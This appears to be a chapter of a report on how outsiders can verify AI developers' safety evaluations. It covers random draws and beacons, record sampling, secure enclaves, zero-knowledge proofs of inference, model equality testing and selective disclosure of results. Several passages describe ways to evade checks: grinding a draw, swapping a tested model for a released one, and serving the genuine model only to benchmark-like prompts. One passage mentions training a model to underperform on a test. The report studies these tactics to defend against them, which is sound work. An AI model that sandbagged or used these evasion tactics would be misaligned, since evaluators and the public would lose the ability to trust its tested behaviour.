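A hash commitment is a simpler way to do this and works for more than two options. Suppose a developer and a government number five evaluators from 0 to 4. The developer commits to 3, the government announces 4, and the developer then reveals its number. The sum is 7, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, so they appoint evaluator 2. All five evaluators are equally likely to be chosen as long as at least one side picks its number at random and neither knows the other's number when it picks.

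### When one side refuses to finish

The developer in this example learns the result before the government does, so if it dislikes evaluator 2, it can claim to have lost the file and ask for another draw. A party that can force one rerun of a coin flip loses only if it loses both flips, which has probability 1/4, so its chance of winning rises from 1/2 to 3/4. With two reruns, its chance is 7/8.

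One remedy is to penalise stopping. A fine would have to exceed half of what winning is worth to the developer, because a rerun gives a losing developer an even chance of winning. It is simpler to count a refusal as a loss, so that the government picks the evaluator if the developer doesn't open its number within a day. Both penalties require someone who can tell who stopped and enforce the rule. Blum foresaw that a party might claim it never received a message, so he had the two sides sign their messages and gave a judge the power to make them finish. Rival developers in different countries may not have such a judge.

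Another remedy, a *delay function*, keeps both sides from knowing the result until it is too late to back out. Both publish their numbers within, say, ten minutes. A calculation that takes at least an hour then turns the two numbers into the result, so the side that publishes second cannot tell in time which number would suit it. The usual calculation squares a number repeatedly, each time keeping the remainder after division by a very large number. Extra processors don't help much, because each step needs the result of the one before. This remedy assumes that neither side has much faster hardware than the other believes, and that nobody knows the factors of the large number, which would provide a shortcut.

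Neither remedy helps the public much if the developer and its evaluator are on friendly terms, because they could stage the whole exchange. A *randomness beacon* avoids this by publishing random numbers on a fixed schedule for anyone to use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs one, described in its *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*. NIST's reference design publishes a signed, time-stamped value of 512 random bits at regular intervals, such as once a minute, and links each value to earlier ones with hashes, as a register of sealed plans would.

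Users of a single beacon have to trust its operator. *A Reference for Randomness Beacons* (Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues, 2019), the draft of NIST's design, describes how a corrupted beacon could generate its supposedly random input by encrypting a counter with a secret key. An accomplice with the key could predict that input, which would look random to everyone else. John Kelsey, one of the designers, told a cryptography mailing list in *NIST Randomness Beacon* (2013) that one beacon "is not worth all that much" because of the trust issues, but that many beacons run by bodies that distrust each other could be worth a lot more.

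The NIST design therefore lets users combine beacons. In each value, a beacon commits to a secret number that it reveals in the next, and the user mixes the numbers from several beacons. The result is unpredictable if at least one beacon is honestly run. But a dishonest operator could wait for the other beacons' numbers and withhold its own if it dislikes the result. Under the draft's rules, the user then abandons the attempt, which gives the operator the same second chance as the developer that lost its file, although everyone can see that the beacon failed.

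drand is a beacon that spreads the trust within a single service. According to the League of Entropy's *Providing publicly verifiable Decentralized Randomness as a Service*, more than twenty independent organisations run it. They generate its key jointly, so no single member knows all of it, and a minimum number must cooperate to produce each value. One silent member can't block a value, and members can't steer it either, because the key and the round determine it completely. As Cloudflare's *Cryptographic Background* sets out, this depends on a limit to how many members are malicious. If enough of them colluded, they could calculate future values in advance, and a developer with friends in that group would know the result of a draw before agreeing to it.

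### BADA55 and the million plausible procedures

Cryptography provides a warning about verifiable draws. Much internet encryption relies on elliptic curves, which are equations such as *y*² = *x*³ − 3*x* + *b*, where *b* is a very large number. A standards body publishes a curve for everyone to use. If it secretly knew how to break one curve in a million, it could publish one of those curves and read other people's messages. Standards bodies have therefore tried to show that they did not pick the numbers in their curves for a hidden reason.

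In *How to manipulate curve standards*, a paper written as if to advise a saboteur, Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2015) examined how far these assurances can be trusted. They knew of no secret weakness, so they used a harmless stand-in. They called a curve "weak" if its numbers contained the characters BADA55 when written in hexadecimal, which uses the digits 0 to 9 and the letters A to F. The curve also had to pass the public security checks.

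One common assurance is to publish a *seed*, a starting number from which anyone can recompute the curve with a hash function, as NIST did for its curves. The body then can't choose *b* directly, but it can try one seed after another and publish the one whose curve it likes. Trying many inputs to a supposedly random procedure until one gives a favourable result is called *grinding*. With 41 graphics cards, Bernstein and colleagues took seven hours to find a seed for which *b* starts with BADA55EC, as only one number in 4.3 billion does.

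Brainpool, a German consortium, distrusted unexplained seeds and took its own from the digits of the mathematical constant *e*. Cryptographers call such values *nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers*, because nobody can have tampered with *e*. But somebody still has to decide how to turn *e* into a curve, and whether to use *e* at all. The researchers listed choices that a standards body could easily justify:

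| Choice in the procedure | Options counted (rounded) |
|---|---|
| Constant, such as π, *e*, √2 or cos(1), or one divided by it | 34 |
| Where to start reading its digits, and whether to round | 3 |
| Hash function | 10 |
| Size and position of the counter that moves to the next candidate | 9 |
| Length of the input and order of its bytes | 12 |
| How the seeds for the curve's two coefficients are related | 8 |

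No row looks alarming on its own, but the rounded counts multiply to about 880,000 procedures. The researchers put the total at roughly 2²⁰, or just over a million. Each procedure had about a one in 136,000 chance of putting BADA55 into the curve's first coefficient, so about eight should succeed. The researchers picked one that starts from cos(1), and they had an excuse for every step. For instance, they could defend cos(1) because an older hash function had used sin(1), and their own hash function because it was the newest standard.

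The researchers also published a second procedure, based on *e*, whose curve contains the same characters. This helped them answer the same suspicion that the standards bodies faced. With only one example, readers might have suspected them of generating a few curves, noticing an amusing string in one and pretending it had been the target all along. A second example with the same string made that explanation much less likely.

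As a further assurance, researchers at Microsoft proposed dropping the constants and taking the smallest number that meets the criteria. This leaves the standards body less freedom, but it still sets the criteria and defines "smallest". Bernstein and colleagues counted hundreds of thousands of plausible versions of these rules, enough to target a weakness found in one curve in 100,000.

The study doesn't claim that anyone sabotaged a real standard. Its weakest point is the count of plausible procedures, because the researchers inferred what the public would accept from what it had accepted before and did not survey anyone. But the conclusion would hold even if the count were much too high. If people rejected nine out of ten of the procedures, there would still be a 54% chance that at least one of the remaining 100,000 or so produced BADA55.

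The researchers also found that the procedure in Brainpool's standard did not produce most of the curves printed in the standard, although a later Brainpool document gave a procedure that did. They found no earlier discussion of the mismatch, which suggests that very few people had tried the check that was supposed to make the curves trustworthy.

*Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (2016), a follow-up to the BADA55 work, gives the general formula. If a fraction ε of all outcomes has some property and the chooser has *N* independent options, the chance that at least one option has it is 1 − (1 − ε)*ᴺ*. For a one-in-a-million property and 2²⁰ options, this is 1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶, or about 65%. (With exactly a million options it is 63%.)

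An AI developer could easily have as many options when it draws by lot. Suppose it can choose after the fact among three beacons, four ways of ordering the list, three formulas for turning a random number into a position on the list, and any minute of the past 20 days. That makes 3 × 4 × 3 × 28,800 combinations, or just over a million. The developer could then get a one-in-a-million result about 65% of the time and publicly show, in a way others can check, how it was derived from an honest beacon. For a draw among five evaluators, it would need only a handful of these options to get its favourite.

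### What to fix before the draw

A draw takes a random number that a beacon publishes at a certain time, uses a formula to turn it into a position on a list, and picks the item at that position. Suppose the beacon gives 7 and the formula takes the remainder after dividing by 5, so the draw picks position 2. A developer that can still reorder the list can put its favourite at position 2. If the list is fixed but the formula isn't, it can add one to the remainder and get position 3. If both are fixed but the time is open, it can wait for a number that suits it. Control over any one of these is enough to steer the draw, so all three must be fixed before the beacon publishes the number.

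Kelsey and colleagues give similar advice for choosing which polling places to audit after an election. The organiser should specify the beacon, the exact time, the list of polling places, how many to draw and the computer program that will draw them. The organiser should also say what happens if the beacon fails, as beacons sometimes do. According to Quantum Computing Report, a quantum beacon called CURBy produced a value in 99.7% of attempts in its first 40 days. If nobody has agreed on a fallback, someone has to choose a new time when other random numbers are already public, and could pick one that gives the draw they want.

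The draft also recommends writing all of this in a statement and mixing the statement's hash with the beacon's number, which ties the result to the exact text. But an organiser who writes the statement after the beacon has published can keep changing the punctuation until the draw gives the result they want. For draws not announced in advance, the draft suggests a default time of noon, preferably on the first of the month. This stops the organiser from choosing a time to get a particular result, but they can still choose the wording to get one. A developer should therefore publish the statement before the beacon publishes its number. Sealing the statement is less safe, because the developer could seal several versions, as with the twelve training plans.

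Even careful people make mistakes with these details. In one of the draft's examples, the statement specifies the beacon value for 22 February 2019, but the formula below it uses the value for 4 July 2018. In a real draw, this mistake would leave two defensible results, and the developer could argue for the one it preferred. A second person should run the program on an old beacon value before anyone publishes the statement.

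### Sampling records

An evaluator can also choose by lot which records to read. Suppose a developer hands over 1,000 records of safety tests and has altered 50 of them. The evaluator has time to check 30 and will recognise any altered record it reads. The chance that the first record drawn is clean is 950/1,000, the chance that the second is also clean is 949/999, and so on. Multiplying all 30 fractions gives a 0.21 chance that every record drawn is clean, so the evaluator has a 0.79 chance of catching at least one altered record. If the developer picks the 30 records instead, it can reduce that chance to zero by picking only from the 950 clean ones.

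| Records checked, out of 1,000 | 50 altered | 10 altered | 1 altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 79% | 26% | 3% |
| 100 | 99.6% | 65% | 10% |
| 300 | Over 99.9% | 97% | 30% |

Random sampling is good at catching widespread tampering but poor at finding a single damning record, so an evaluator with a specific suspicion should also be free to choose extra records.

Even a little freedom over the draw removes much of this protection. Each random sample of 30 has a 21% chance of containing no altered record. If the developer can choose among five beacon times after seeing their values, the chance that at least one gives a clean sample is 69%, and with 20 times it is 99%. Excusing missing records also weakens the check. If the developer may report up to two of the drawn records as lost, the evaluator detects the alterations only when the sample contains three or more altered records, and the chance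 of detection falls from 79% to 19%. The agreement should therefore count a missing record as a failed one.

Kelsey and colleagues point out that a producer who can predict the sample in a quality check can falsify everything outside it. A developer that learns the sample before handing over the records could restore the 30 that the evaluator will read. The developer should therefore hand over a hash of every record before the beacon publishes its number. It then has a short deadline to produce the records drawn, which the evaluator checks against the hashes.

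No AI developer appears to have used a public draw of this kind. The reported terms of the 2026 evaluation agreements don't include one, and NIST lists clinical trials, court cases, audits of officials, product checks and lotteries as example uses of its beacon, but not AI evaluations. A developer may have sampled records at random in private, but outsiders would have to trust that it did. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo would be an easy place to start, since OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview. OpenAI could publish the number of employees on the relevant teams, give Apollo a numbered list of them and use drand to pick ten. This would take OpenAI little effort and reveal no secrets to the public.

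### Rigged lists and unlucky draws

Drawing at random does not correct a rigged list. If the developer leaves the 50 altered records off the list, no sample will include them, even if nobody has tampered with the beacon. The evaluator needs a second source to check that the list is complete, such as the log of the computers that ran the tests or serial numbers that would show a gap. For a list of evaluators, it matters who decides which candidates are eligible. In Gujarat, the regulator decided.

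A random draw can also pick someone who can't do the job. If two of ten candidates have never tested a model for biological risk, a draw from all ten will pick one of them a fifth of the time. Screening candidates first solves this, but strict requirements can shrink the list until only the developer's favourites are left. Both sides should agree on the requirements before they know which candidates meet them. For a task that needs several skills, they can draw one evaluator from each field instead of drawing them all from a single list.

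A fair draw can give a result that looks unfair. If four of ten acceptable evaluators have worked for the developer before, a draw of three will select only evaluators with such ties one time in 30. The public would find it hard to believe that this draw was fair, but the developer should not draw again to calm critics, because a rerun that depends on who dislikes the result has the same weakness as the coin flip. If such a panel would be unacceptable, the rules should exclude it before the draw, for example by allowing at most one evaluator with past ties to the developer.

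## Proving that the agreed test was run on the agreed model

Even if two sides draw a test fairly, the developer can still choose which model to test. Suppose a model must score below 45 on a test of dangerous biology skills. The developer could test a cautious version that refuses most of the questions, report its score truthfully, and then release a version that answers them. On a test where a high score looks good, it could test a more capable model than the one it releases. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* gives the example of a company that covertly uses a more expensive model to inflate its performance figures.

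An evaluator could confirm that the agreed test was run on the agreed model by running it on a copy of the model, but developers guard their weights closely. If the developer runs the test instead, it sees the questions and can train its next model on them. Secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs each solve part of this problem. Both are still at the research stage, and no developer appears to have published an evaluation of a frontier model that relied on either.

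### Running a sealed test inside secure hardware

A *secure enclave* is a part of a computer whose memory is encrypted and cut off from the rest, so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or change what runs there. Its processor can sign a hardware attestation that lists hashes of the software it loaded. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed an evaluation around such enclaves for a developer and an evaluator who distrust each other:

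1. The evaluator and a regulator agree on the questions and the grading program.
2. The enclave starts from publicly available software and creates two keys, a public one for encrypting files and a secret one that never leaves it. It publishes the public key with an attestation.
3. The developer checks the attestation and sends its model, encrypted with the public key. The evaluator does the same with the test.
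4. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test and produces a single overall result.
5. It signs a statement that ties this result to the hashes of the model, the questions and the grading program, and publishes it in a public log.

The questions stay hidden from the developer and the weights from the evaluator. Neither can swap a file unnoticed, because the file's hash would change. If xAI had tested its models on MASK this way, the grading program's hash in the log would have differed between Grok 4 and Grok 4.5, because xAI used a different program for each. After release, the developer can also serve the model from an enclave that starts only if the model's hash matches the one in the log, and that signs every reply.

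Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to 4 bits per weight to fit. The enclave had no graphics processor (GPU) and produced 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU. The paper reports that the enclave cost 21.7 times as much as the GPU, but the prices it lists, $5.80 and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens, give a ratio of about 48. The 21.7 figure is the ratio for an ordinary processor without an enclave. The researchers expected an enclave with a GPU to cost perhaps five times as much as normal use, but they did not build one, and in 2025 they could not combine several secure GPUs to run a larger model.

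Compression also affected the result. The compressed model in the enclave answered 51.4% of questions correctly on MMLU, a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version, which also had a larger context. A gap that size could easily decide whether a model passes a test with a pass mark. An enclave can attest that it made the compressed version from the uncompressed one, but not that the two behave alike.

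Everyone who relies on the result has to trust the hardware's maker, in this case Amazon. That is uncomfortable if the maker has also invested in the developer or sells it computing power. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to read secrets from enclaves or interfere with what they run, so users need a way to reject attestations from hardware with known weaknesses. The two sides could run the same test on hardware from several makers, so that a reader would need to trust only one maker. But each extra machine would hold the model and the questions, and a flaw in any machine could leak both.

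Developers have reasons besides verification to build this kind of system. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents similar tools as a way to protect model weights and users' data. An evaluator might therefore be able to use hardware that a developer has already installed for security, which would be much cheaper than installing hardware just for an evaluation.

### Proving a calculation without showing the model

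A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a calculation was correct without revealing the secret numbers used in it. Verifiers then have to trust the mathematics and the software that implements the proof, rather than a hardware maker.

These proofs are possible because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Most of the work in running a language model is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose *A* has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The developer claims that *A* × *B* = *C*, where *C* has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). To check this, the evaluator picks two random numbers, say 1 and 10, multiplies the first column of *B* by 1 and the second by 10, and adds them, which gives 65 and 87. Multiplying *A* by these gives 65 + 2 × 87 = 239 and 3 × 65 + 4 × 87 = 543. Combining the columns of *C* in the same way gives 19 +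 220 = 239 and 43 + 500 = 543, so the claim passes. If the developer had written 44 instead of 43, the second sum for *C* would have been 544 and the claim would have failed.

For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, this check takes about 300 million multiplications, whereas the usual way of calculating *C* takes a trillion. But the developer must commit to *C* before it learns the random numbers. If it knew the numbers were 1 and 10, it could change 43 and 50 to 53 and 49, which also give 543.

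The mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published this check in 1977. Modern proof systems extend the idea to every step of a model's calculation. They usually take the random numbers from a hash of what the developer has already committed to, so no evaluator needs to be present. The check hides nothing by itself, so a zero-knowledge system also masks the numbers it reveals to prevent anyone from learning anything about the weights from them.

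*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies such proofs to whole evaluations. The developer publishes a hash of its weights and runs the test as usual. For each answer, it then generates a proof that the weights with that hash produce that answer to the question. Anyone can check the proofs and add up the score. With a further proof, the developer can reveal the score without the individual answers. If a user later doubts a reply from the released model, the developer can prove that the reply came from weights with the same hash.

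These proofs were impractical for anything but very small models. Proving a single output from a language model with 250,000 parameters, less than a millionth of the size of the largest models today, took 46 minutes, and the developer needed a 219-gigabyte key file. At that rate, proving 1,000 one-token answers would take 32 days on one machine.

ZKAudit, a system described in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), also covers training. It first proves that a model's weights came from training on a dataset whose hash is public, using public randomness. It then proves the answer to an agreed question about the data and the weights. For example, this could show that a set of test questions was not in the training data, as long as the developer did not train the model on anything else afterwards. ZKAudit reveals the model's architecture, and it cannot detect harmful examples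 planted in the data.

### From toy models to 400 billion parameters

Proofs have become much faster since then. zkLLM, another system from 2024, handled models of up to 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes per run. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports a test on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. One H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, proved about 110 tokens per second. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) adds that, by Anthropic's account, an earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. At 110 tokens per second, FlashProve would need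 about nine seconds.

A second system followed the same month. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proved outputs from models of about 32 billion parameters on one GPU.

| System | Largest language model tried | Proving time | Checking time | Are the weights hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues (2024) | 250,000 parameters | 46 minutes per output | 3 seconds | Yes |
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | Under 15 minutes per run | 2 seconds (for a model of 7 billion) | Yes |
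| FlashProve (November 2026) | 400 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens | 17 to 21 seconds | Yes, but not the architecture |
| Sable (November 2026) | About 32 billion | 92.5 seconds per 4,096 tokens | 19 to 56 seconds | No |

Each Sable proof reveals a little about the model, so the system isn't zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights. Sable therefore suits cases where the weights are already public, or where the developer trusts the auditor with a limited number of proofs.

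Proving still takes much more computation than running a model normally. FlashProve uses about 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary software needs to process the same text, and Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as Solberg's own software for running the model. A company would hesitate to produce a proof for every customer's request, but an evaluation needs far fewer proofs. At Solberg's estimate of 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, 1,000 test questions of that length would cost $64. I expect text length to be a bigger obstacle than cost. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens and Solberg tested Sable on up to 16,384, but an AI agent working on a long task can easily use more than either.

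Software errors are another concern. Anthropic used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify FlashProve's protocol and a slow reference version of its checking program. The fast version has not been verified this way, although it agreed with the slow version on every test. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the working code all match. Anthropic has released the code but does not maintain it, and UA.News reports no plans to deploy FlashProve at Anthropic or elsewhere.

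### The proven model is not quite the one in use

Models normally run on floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on how many requests a server handles at once. A proof needs a calculation that always gives the same result, so FlashProve and Sable produce proofs for an integer version of the model, with every rounding step fixed. This version often behaves a little differently from the original. According to Solberg, FlashProve's integer model disagreed with the 16-bit model about the most likely next token at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. For Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B, the figure was 13.7%.

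Small disagreements add up over a long reply. If they were independent and occurred at 6.8% of positions, a 100-token reply would match fully less than once in 1,000 times. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from ordinary inference matched the integer model's first choice at every position, so an honest developer would have failed a strict check on all of them.

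A developer could avoid the problem by serving the integer version to everyone. Solberg's software does this, and it generated text at 79% of the speed of a common 8-bit version when handling 32 requests at a time. On two newer Qwen models, the integer version lost at most 1.7 percentage points on two standard tests. The slower speed and lower scores are modest drawbacks for a developer that wants its evaluation to apply exactly to its product, but few customers would ask for that.

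The alternative is to accept small deviations, but evaluators should be wary of doing so. By default, FlashProve checks one token per request. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but doesn't require each one to match the model's top-ranked token exactly. It also doesn't check how the model picked among likely tokens, or whether the developer cut the reply short. Sable checks all of these.

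*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) keeps ordinary floating-point arithmetic and proves only a random sample of the calculation. If half of the blocks in a calculation are wrong, the chance that 105 randomly chosen blocks all look right is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even a developer that retries 2⁶⁴ times in the hope of a lucky sample has a chance of only about one in two trillion. But at the default setting, a developer can replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and always pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much work.

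Song chose these limits to catch companies that save money by running a cheaper model, and explicitly excluded small changes made to a reply after the full calculation. Those changes matter to an evaluator. If a 200-token reply ends with the answer "B", changing that one token, or 0.5% of the reply, is enough to change the score. Sampling of this kind therefore suits customers better than evaluators. Song's paper is also a single-author preprint, and its complete proofs cover much smaller models than FlashProve's.

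*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes another sampling method, which commits to a record of the whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof on a model of 7 billion parameters. It then opens a small part of the record for checking, which reveals some of the model's weights. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends sampling for high volumes of requests and full zero-knowledge proofs for audits on demand. An evaluation before release is an audit on demand, and full proofs for short answers no longer take enough computation to justify using a weaker method.

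### Checking which model the public gets

Proving a model's score is of limited use if the developer then releases a different model. Participants at a 2026 workshop paid particular attention to proving which version of a model is running, which *AViD Workshop 2026* describes as technically tractable and commercially useful. Until developers offer such proofs, outsiders can compare the replies they receive with those of the model the evaluator tested.

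*Model Equality Testing* (2024) uses a standard statistical approach to check whether a public service is running the reference model. The tester sends the same prompts to both, collects several replies from each, and calculates whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain. The best test compared the replies as strings of characters and detected a typical alteration about 77% of the time, with an average of ten replies per prompt. The researchers then tried it on 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, and found that eleven gave replies that differed from those of the weights Meta had published.

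The test does not show why replies differ. A company may have compressed the model to save money, added a watermark or fixed a fault. At the usual 5% significance level, the test will also flag about one in 20 honest services, so a failed test justifies questioning the company but does not prove deception.

A pass is even weaker evidence. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examined several ways to escape detection, including compressing the model, replacing it for a random share of requests and using the genuine model only for prompts that look like a benchmark. Tests based on text alone were unreliable against subtle changes and companies that adapted to the test. The probabilities a model assigns to each token are more informative, but companies often don't reveal them.

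Partial substitution is hard to detect because replies from the tested model dilute the difference. Suppose the tested model answers "yes" to some question 50% of the time and a substitute does so 70% of the time. If every reply comes from the substitute, the tester needs about 47 replies for an 80% chance of noticing. If only a tenth of replies come from the substitute, the overall rate is 52% and the tester needs about 4,900 replies. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) estimates the substitute's share of replies in mixed services like this, using a benchmark of 16 models from 10 families. No number of replies is enough if the company can recognise the test prompts and answer them with the tested model.

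Most of this research concerns companies that resell or host other developers' models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied model equality testing to three unofficial resellers, and found that one sold replies as coming from GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini that differed from OpenAI's own. It warns that passing the test does not certify that a service is faithful. Checking a developer is harder because nobody outside the company has its weights to compare with.

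While an evaluator still has access to the model, it can prepare to check whether the public service later runs the same one. It could write several hundred ordinary-looking prompts, keep them secret, and save many replies to each. After release, it could send the same prompts to the public service from accounts that the developer can't identify, and compare the replies. The developer would need to disclose any system prompt or filter it added in between, since these also change the replies.

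If developers could prove which model produced an individual reply, users could check much more reliably by asking for proof only after the reply arrives. The developer would have to choose a model before knowing which replies it would have to prove. If 1% of replies came from a different model, 300 random requests for proof would have a 95% chance of catching at least one. But this works only if an honest developer can nearly always produce a valid proof, and the 192 failed replies show that this is not yet possible with ordinary inference.

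### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof or an attestation ties a score to the hash of a model. It does not show that the developer submitted its most capable model, or that it had not trained that model to do badly on this kind of test. A weak prompt or a missing tool can also hide a dangerous ability without invalidating the proof. South and colleagues accept that a verified evaluation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". A proof would have confirmed that Grok 4 scored 0.43 on MASK, below xAI's threshold of one half, but it would not have shown whether that threshold made sense.

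A proof also doesn't show how many other runs took place. A developer with 20 set-ups could prove all of them and publish only the lowest score. Secure hardware handles this better than zero-knowledge proofs because the evaluator has to send the encrypted questions for every run, so it knows how many runs there were. The developer also can't practise on the questions, because it never sees them. With FlashProve or Sable, the developer generates the proof on its own machines and has to see the questions to do so. An evaluator can still ask for the model's hash before sending the questions, which stops the developer from tuning that model to the test. Afterwards, the evaluator should assume that the questions are no longer secret.

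| Method | Running cost | Who learns what | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure hardware | About 48 times a GPU's cost in the 2025 prototype | Neither side sees the other's files unless the hardware fails | The agreed test, and later replies if the developer serves the model from an enclave |
| Zero-knowledge proof | About 72 to 94 times ordinary GPU time for FlashProve | Developer sees the questions; evaluator does not see the weights | Every answer that the developer proves |
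| Statistical comparison | The price of some hundreds or thousands of replies | Developer sees the prompts but may not recognise them | Large differences between the tested and the public model |
| Embedded evaluator | Months of skilled work | Evaluator sees many of the developer's secrets | The choice of test, other runs and the reasons for them, while it has access |

An embedded evaluator costs far more than the proofs. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI comes to roughly 500 working days, which would be $750,000 at an assumed $1,500 a day. But the evaluator can find problems that nobody thought to write a claim about, such as an untested second model that the company uses internally. It can also ask why the developer chose one test over another. However, it sees only what the contract allows. Outsiders also have to trust its account of what it found, whereas anyone can check a proof years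 later without access to the developer.

The two approaches therefore work best together, and an evaluator can start checking before the cryptography is ready. METR could record the hash of the weights it tests at Anthropic. If its access extends to the machines that serve customers, it could then compare that hash with the files on those machines on release day and at random times afterwards. Outsiders would still have to trust METR's result, but a developer that swapped the model after the evaluation would run a real risk of getting caught.

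## Checking a finished commitment for signs of selection

Most people who have to rely on a commitment first read it after the developer has chosen its terms and run the tests. If nobody sealed a plan, drew lots or recorded the model's hash at the time, they have only what the developer published. They can still ask which results are missing, and how the developer's choices compare with the alternatives it didn't choose.

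### What silence reveals

Suppose ten developers have each run the same safety test. Their scores are 10, 20 and so on up to 100, and a higher score means a safer model. Each developer can publish its score or stay silent, but cannot fake it. If all ten stayed silent, readers would assume the average, 55, so everyone with 60 or more would rather publish. That leaves scores from 10 to 50, which average 30, so the developers with 40 and 50 publish too. For the same reason, the developer with 30 publishes next, and then the one with 20. Only the developer with 10 stays silent, and readers can work out its score.

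Economists call this *unravelling*. The usual references are Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981). Milgrom gives the example of a salesman whose buyers expect anything he withholds about his product to be unfavourable.

Commitments need checking for missing results because unravelling, in which readers assume the worst about anything withheld, does not work perfectly. Studies of real markets have often found less disclosure than the theory predicts. Unravelling requires that publishing takes little money or effort, that readers can verify what they see and that they think hard about what they don't see. Senders and readers must also agree on what counts as good news. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) discusses senders who are unsure what their audience wants. AI developers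 are often in this position, because a high score on a hacking test may attract customers and alarm a government.

The most important premise for AI is that readers know the developer has a result. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) explains why managers might withhold information even when publishing it would cost their company nothing. If investors can't tell whether a manager has any information, a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with no news.

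Suppose every score from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and readers judge a silent developer by the average score they would expect from it. If there is a 75% chance that the developer ran the test, it does best to hide any score below 33. Half of silent developers then never ran the test and would be expected to score 50, while the other half are hiding scores that average 17. Readers who see no score therefore expect 33, so a developer that scored 30 gains by staying silent.

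| Chance that the developer ran the test | It hides scores below | Share of silent developers that are hiding a score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | 29% |
| 75% | 33 | 50% |
| 96% | 17 | 80% |
| 99% | 9 | 90% |

If there is even a 1% chance that a developer never ran a test, it can hide the worst scores by staying silent, because readers can't be sure that it has any scores to report. Readers should therefore ask the company to state in writing whether it ran the test. If it did, it then has to admit that it has a result, lie or refuse to answer, and an auditor can check its statement against computing records.

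A developer can also avoid a bad result by not running a test it expects to fail, so a commitment should specify which tests are compulsory. Or it can blame an unwelcome result on a technical fault. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose checks are sometimes inconclusive. The seller can stay silent about a bad product because buyers may think the check produced no result. A list of runs should therefore include those that failed or were abandoned.

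### When a selected result is informative

A developer that does publish can still choose which of its results to show. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, proved that this sometimes leaves readers better informed. They compared readers who see a random result with readers who know they are seeing the highest of several. The highest result is more informative than a random one if the noise in the results is normally distributed, but less informative if the noise is exponential, which makes extremely high results more common.

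The highest or lowest of several normal draws varies less than a single draw. In the earlier example, where 20 set-ups had a standard deviation of 4 points, the lowest of the 20 scores has a standard deviation of only 2.1. A reader who knows that the developer ran 20 set-ups can add the expected bias of 7.5 points back to the lowest score and get a better estimate of the average than a single random score would give. But with exponential noise, the highest of 20 results has a standard deviation about 26% larger than that of a single result.

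This does little to reassure someone reading a developer's report, because the correction depends on the number of runs. If the reader knows only that there were between one and 20 runs, the right correction could be anything from zero to 7.5 points. Di Tillio and colleagues state in a 2018 draft that the main result is about *anticipated* selection. The set-ups also need to be independent, since picking the lowest score does not reduce an error they all share.

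How the developer selects also matters. Suppose it tries one set-up after another until a score falls below the threshold of 45, then publishes that score. If its set-ups average 50, the published score will average 43.1. If they average 52, it will average 43.4, so the more dangerous model looks almost the same. If the developer instead published the lowest of exactly 20 scores, the averages would be 42.5 for the first model and 44.5 for the second. Di Tillio and colleagues found more generally that, when noise is normally distributed, seeing the highest of a known number of results helps the reader, while seeing only results beyond a fixed mark harms the reader.

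Readers should demand the full list of runs, not only the best ones. Each entry should give the date, model version, set-up and score. Readers can then find the average, the best result and the number of attempts without assuming anything about the noise. A developer that does not want to reveal how its unreleased models perform could replace their names with numbers.

### Private testing on a public leaderboard

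Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, has never required developers to publish such a list. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the source of the earlier count of 27 private variants from Meta, drew on two million comparisons of 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find private variants, the researchers collected 5,800 random comparisons from the site in early 2025 and recorded how the anonymous models identified themselves.

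"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports ten private variants from Google, another 16 from Meta on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images, and none from academic labs. The researchers inferred that only some developers knew they could test several variants.

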